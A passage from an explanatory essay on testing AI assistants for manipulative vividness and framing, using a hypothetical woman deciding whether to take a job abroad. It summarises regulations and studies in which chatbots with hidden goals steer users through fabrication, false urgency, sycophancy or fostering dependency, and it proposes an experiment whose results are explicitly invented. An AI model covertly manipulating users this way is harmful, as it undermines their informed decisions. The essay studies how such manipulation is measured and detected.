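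The ability to respond to a correction also doesn't help someone who never receives one. If the assistant leaves out the clause that allows a third year abroad, Mara may have no reason to look for it. She may learn about it only after signing, when she can still revise her motive but not her decision.

### A procedure for Mara

Suppose Mara has just read the scene at the door and the employer wants an answer in two weeks. She writes down how strongly she leans towards going, from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to go), along with her main reason. She repeats this after each step.

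She first waits four days without rereading the scene or discussing the job with the assistant. If her dread fades, it may have depended on the impression the scene made. If it persists, she goes on to the next step without assuming that the dread is sound.

She then reads an equally vivid account in favour of going, perhaps describing a Wednesday at the new job, based on what an employee there has told her. That evening she rings her father, who asks about her dinner and tells her about a film he has already described twice. A day later she rereads the original scene to check whether she leans towards whichever account she read last.

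Next, she looks for errors, preferably with help from someone other than the assistant. She learns from the doctor that her father is just as likely not to recognize her if she stays. She reads the contract and finds the clause about a third year. She should look for errors on both sides, because a friend who wanted her to go might correct only the first error.

Finally, she puts her earlier notes away and decides again, writing down her reasons afresh. Her scores might follow any of these patterns:

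| When she records her leaning | Responds to reasons | Follows the last account | Doesn't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the scene | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| After four days | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| After the account in favour of going | 45 | 80 | 25 |
| After rereading the scene | 43 | 25 | 25 |
| After looking for errors | 60 | 40 | 25 |

The middle pattern is a warning that she shouldn't decide straight after reading either account. The last pattern is harder to interpret, so the judge needs to look at her reasons. If she still writes "because he'll forget me if I go", what the doctor said hasn't changed her motive. But she might write that she wants to see her father fifty times a year instead of four. The doctor's correction doesn't count against that reason, so her score can reasonably stay at 25.

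Before she replies to the employer, she should find out how much of each decision she could undo. If she went, she could probably come home early, but she wouldn't get back the months she had missed with her father. If she refused, the employer might offer the job to someone else that afternoon. She could ask for a later start or a trial period, which would give her longer to reconsider.

If she has only one day to answer, she should ring the doctor first, because she won't find out by waiting that the odds are the same either way.

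## Testing an AI system for manipulative vividness and framing

Mara's friend can ask about her Sunday calls and show her a rival frame the next day, but a regulator or an AI company can't do that for everyone who uses an assistant. They have to judge the whole system, so they need rules about how it may influence people and tests that show whether it follows those rules.

### What current rules allow

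Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

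A moving description can therefore be legal. If the honest version of the scene at the door changed Mara's mind by helping her understand her father's illness, it improved her ability to decide. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban, lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided the system is open about its aims and gives people accurate, relevant information. The dishonest version that Mara's employer arranged is much more likely to fall under the ban, though a lawyer could still dispute whether missing out on a job is significant harm.

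Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions if the appeal is "accurate and relevant". It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, meaning their capacity to form and revise beliefs and aims in response to reasons. It also counts deliberately creating a false impression through "selective framings" or technically true statements as deception. By this standard, the honest scene is acceptable because the odds are right and Mara knows they are the same if she stays. The framing "two years out of forty" would break the rule if Claude chose it to keep her from thinking about how long her father would know her.

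OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance built around five values, including facilitating human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes guidance that the model should consider how users might respond to consequences they had overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. The model can point out, for example, that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made.

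Under that guidance, Mara's assistant could remind her of her father's illness, but it couldn't steer her towards staying just because it expected her to prefer that in the end. The guidance helps less in deciding whether the reminder should be one sentence or a page. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases.

A tester still has to turn words such as "impairing" and "relevant" into something measurable. Researchers have tried counting manipulative tactics, recording changes in people's beliefs or choices, and checking whether people make more mistakes.

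### Scoring the tactics in a conversation

The cheapest test is to have one AI model read another's conversations and look for manipulative tactics. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogManip* with 1,000 invented situations. In each, GPT-4o played a user with a particular personality and weaknesses, and the tested model played an assistant with a main objective hidden from the user. After four turns, GPT-4o read the tested model's replies and private reasoning, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency, encouraging dependency and emotional blackmail.

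Yue and colleagues tested 13 models, and four of them (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Life-planning situations, the nearest to Mara's, were among the worst, averaging more than five strategies per conversation. The scorer detected no flat denials of fact, but it often detected sycophancy and obfuscation.

CogManip mainly detects tactics, but it also has an index of how well the user kept their independent judgment. Average scores on that index fell as manipulation scores rose (a correlation of −0.89). The index seems to measure damage to reasoning, but a language model played the user, so the result can't show that a person's reasoning would suffer in the same way.

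An accurate emotional description needn't count as manipulation under CogManip, because most of its categories are faults, such as emotional blackmail, rather than emotions. The tested model's private reasoning might even show why it chose a frightening scene. But if the situation doesn't include the doctor's estimate, the scorer can't distinguish fear that fits the facts from exaggerated fear.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. About two-thirds then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these conversations,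 the model had instructions to use manipulative cues. In the other half, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive people or invent facts. The remaining participants turned over cards with arguments for one side.

A second model searched the policy conversations for eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the goal. Two of the cues, false promises and false urgency, are faults by definition. But an honest reply might contain others, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The honest scene in Mara's case appeals to her fear, so it would count against the assistant unless the scorer also checked whether the facts justified that fear.

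The number of cues was also a poor guide to how much the conversation changed people's minds. On public policy, both versions of Gemini moved people more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant moving Gemini's way. This doesn't prove that such appeals make people less persuadable, since Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting.

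Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested more directly whether tactic detectors can predict influence. In their study, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden incentive, which was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or beneficial. Participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

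Shen and colleagues then ran four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on all the conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, at 0.14. Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. But these predictions accounted for only about 15% to 21% of the variation and were wrong by 14 to 17 points on average. A company therefore can't yet replace human participants with a model that predicts their reactions.

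PUPPET measures changes in belief, which aren't necessarily for the worse. Someone who became more confident that AI can offer emotional support may have learned something from a good conversation. A tester who treated every large change as manipulation would fail an accurate description of dementia whenever people learned a lot from it.

### Measuring changed choices

Researchers can more easily tell whether an influence did harm when they know which option is best. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or about emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants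 rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again.

Some of the chatbots were meant to benefit the user, while others secretly promoted a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. In the scenarios about money, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, but its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. Most people who talked to the manipulative chatbot still described it as helpful.

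A third chatbot had both a hidden goal and a list of established psychological tactics, but it produced about as many harmful switches as the one with only a hidden goal. In the emotional scenarios, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and guilty in only 5.1%, so a tester who looked only for fear and guilt would have missed most of what it did.

Sabour and colleagues detected changes in people's choices. Their main measure relies on a list of good and harmful options, so an emotional description wouldn't count against the AI in itself. A moving account that led someone to face a conflict would count as a success, but an accurate account that led someone to withdraw from one would count against the AI, even if that person had good reasons to withdraw. Nobody can draw up such a list for Mara, because the right choice depends partly on what she cares about.

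*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided this problem by offering people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

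*The Illusion of Choice* comes closer to testing framing. Its chatbot looked up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading sources among those documents and told the chatbot to reframe what it found. In decisions with a known right answer, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. The experiment combined misleading sources with slanted framing, so it can't show how much harm the framing would have done by itself.

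These two studies give the best evidence of damaged reasoning, since no difference in values could make the worse fund the right choice. Under their method, an accurate emotional description wouldn't count against a system if people still chose just as well. But the method works only where a choice has a right answer. To use it on a decision like Mara's, a tester has to find a part of the decision that has a right answer, such as the chance that her father won't recognise her.

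### Warning people during the conversation

Some researchers have tried showing users the tactics during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled manipulative replies, and users could open a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

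People without the warnings moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, and people with the warnings moved 3.30. Part of the 15-point movement may not have been caused by the chatbot, because participants chose from topics on which their first ratings were low, and low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate again. This rise can't explain the 12-point gap between the groups, since both chose their topics in the same way.

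DISARM took its labels from the chatbot, which planned its tactic before writing each reply. A company checking someone else's system wouldn't have those plans. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. If people who study manipulation only moderately agree on which tactic a reply contains, a tester shouldn't rely much on an automatic count.

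The experiment's larger gap is that every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. The warnings may have helped people see through bad advice or made them distrust whatever the chatbot wrote. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to put the same warnings on an honest chatbot. If a label reading "emotional pressure" appeared under the honest version of Mara's scene, she might dismiss a description that was accurate and useful to her. Smith and colleagues measured participants' beliefs and their trust in the chatbot, so their results don't show whether DISARM's users reasoned better.

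### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It separates vividness from one-sidedness and tests whether each has the same effect on people who already hold the relevant motive as on people who don't. Unlike the future-self studies, it includes a group that reads the same information in plain words.

Suppose the testers recruit 800 adults with a living parent. Two weeks before the experiment, participants answer a long questionnaire, with questions about how often they see or ring their parent and what they have given up to spend time with them. The testers use these answers to pick 400 people who, like Mara, clearly want time with their parent, and 400 who, like Tom, don't. They leave out anyone whose parent has dementia, because the experiment could distress them.

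Everyone then imagines Mara's choice with their own parent in her father's place. The job abroad lasts two years, and the doctor expects the parent to know them for about five. On any visit in the second year, there is a 10% chance that the parent won't recognise them, whether they go or stay. Within each group of 400, the testers randomly give 100 people each of these replies:

- The plain, balanced reply covers the case for going and the case for staying in flat wording. It gives the odds under both options and uses both "two years out of forty" and "two of the five years".
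- The vivid, balanced reply gives the same facts, but describes a good visit, a bad visit and a working day abroad as scenes.
- The plain, one-sided reply gives only points against going. It says that the parent may not recognise them on one visit in ten if they go, but not that the chance is the same if they stay. It also uses only "two of the five years".
- The vivid, one-sided reply has the same content as the plain, one-sided reply and includes the bad visit, word for word as in the vivid, balanced reply.

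All four replies are about the same length, and every factual statement in them is accurate. The system under test can draft them, but the testers should check each draft against one sheet of facts.

After reading, participants say whether they would take the job. They also estimate the chance that their parent won't recognise them on a visit, both if they go and if they stay. Both answers should be 10%, so anyone who gives a higher figure for going has made a factual mistake, whatever their values. A week later, everyone reads the plain, balanced reply and decides again.

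Each row in this table stands for 100 people. The fourth column shows how many percentage points, on average, people thought going would add to the chance of not being recognised. The correct answer is 0.

| Wants time with parent | Reply | Turn the job down | Risk wrongly blamed on going | Turn it down a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Plain, balanced | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Yes | Vivid, balanced | 60 | 2 | 57 |
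| Yes | Plain, one-sided | 50 | 6 | 43 |
| Yes | Vivid, one-sided | 85 | 19 | 52 |
| No | Plain, balanced | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| No | Vivid, balanced | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| No | Plain, one-sided | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| No | Vivid, one-sided | 45 | 18 | 22 |

### Reading the differences

When the replies were balanced, 60 of the people who want time with their parent turned the job down after the vivid version and 40 after the plain one, a difference of 20 percentage points. Among the others, the difference was only 2 points. If vividness amplifies a motive instead of creating one, it should mainly affect people who already have that motive, as it did here. Their estimates of the risk stayed almost correct, and most of the difference was still there a week later. The testers would have no good reason to object to the vivid, balanced reply.

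The one-sided replies produced a different pattern. Vividness raised refusals from 50 to 85 among people who wanted time with their parent, and from 20 to 45 among those who didn't. The wish for time with a parent can't explain the second increase. People who read the vivid, one-sided reply also thought that going would add 18 or 19 points to the chance of not being recognised, when it would add nothing. Many changed their minds after reading the balanced reply. Among those who wanted time with their parent, 33 more people switched to accepting the job than to refusing it. These results are good evidence that the vivid, one-sided reply damaged people's reasoning.

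The one-sided, plain reply also did some harm. Among people with the motive, it raised refusals from 40 to 50 and led them to attribute 6 points of risk to going. So the testers can't make a slanted reply safe just by removing its emotional detail.

Simpler tests would have misjudged these replies. Counting appeals to fear would have flagged both vivid replies, although only one misled people. Counting changed choices would have flagged the vivid, balanced reply for moving 20 more people with the motive to refuse. The mistaken estimates distinguish the two vivid replies far better, though they wouldn't reveal a reply that kept the odds clear but still panicked people. The second decision a week later partly guards against that.

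With 100 people in each row, chance could produce quite large differences. The 20-point effect of vividness in the balanced replies has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The 18-point gap between that effect and the 2-point effect on people without the motive has a margin of about 17 points, so it is barely statistically significant. If vividness had raised refusals only from 40% to 48%, the testers would have needed about 600 people per row, or 4,800 altogether, to detect it reliably.

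The testers also need a mirror-image version, with vivid and slanted replies that favour taking the job. Otherwise they might approve a system that charms people into leaving home much more often than it frightens them into staying.

So far, the experiment has shown only what each kind of reply does to people. To judge the system, the testers also need to know how often it writes each kind when nobody tells it to. They could send it 500 requests for help with decisions like Mara's, supplying the odds each time, and check whether each reply gave those odds for both options and described more than one outcome. People should agree on that more easily than on whether a passage is manipulative. If 60 of the 500 replies were vivid and one-sided, the system would be writing the most harmful kind 12% of the time. The testers could then repeat the requests with a particular operator's instructions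 to see whether the rate rises.

### What no such result could show

An experiment like this compares groups, so it can't establish whether a particular person's decision was sound. In the vivid, balanced group, 60 people with the motive turned the job down, but about 40 of them would probably have done so after the plain reply. Nobody can identify the other 20, or say whether Mara would be among them. The experiment also can't show whether those 20 decided correctly. They may finally have understood what they would miss, or given it too much weight while getting every probability right.

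The testers can randomly assign the replies people read, but they can't randomly assign who wants time with a parent. People who want that time may also be older, less interested in careers or more easily moved by stories. Any of these traits could explain why the vivid, balanced reply affected them more. Matching the groups on such traits would help, though the testers could never match them on everything.

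If the vivid, balanced reply had turned many people without the motive against the job while their estimates stayed correct, that would suggest the reply had created a motive or stirred up another one the questionnaire missed. The result couldn't settle McDowell's question of whether those people had come to see a reason that had been there all along.

A good result in one setting also gives limited assurance about others. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini was most effective on financial questions and least effective on health, and that results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. The proposed experiment tests a single reply on healthy volunteers, who are asked to imagine an illness that Mara's father really has. It can't show how a similar reply would affect someone who is frightened and alone at night, or the effect of two years of evening conversations,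 a much longer period than even the eight-week experiment with covert arguments.

Finally, a system can do wrong without changing anyone's decision. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of a bad outcome from the harm of trying to bypass someone's judgment, which they think occurs even when the attempt fails. If Mara's employer secretly told the assistant to frighten staff into staying and they all left anyway, the experiment would show no effect, even though the employer had tried to manipulate them.
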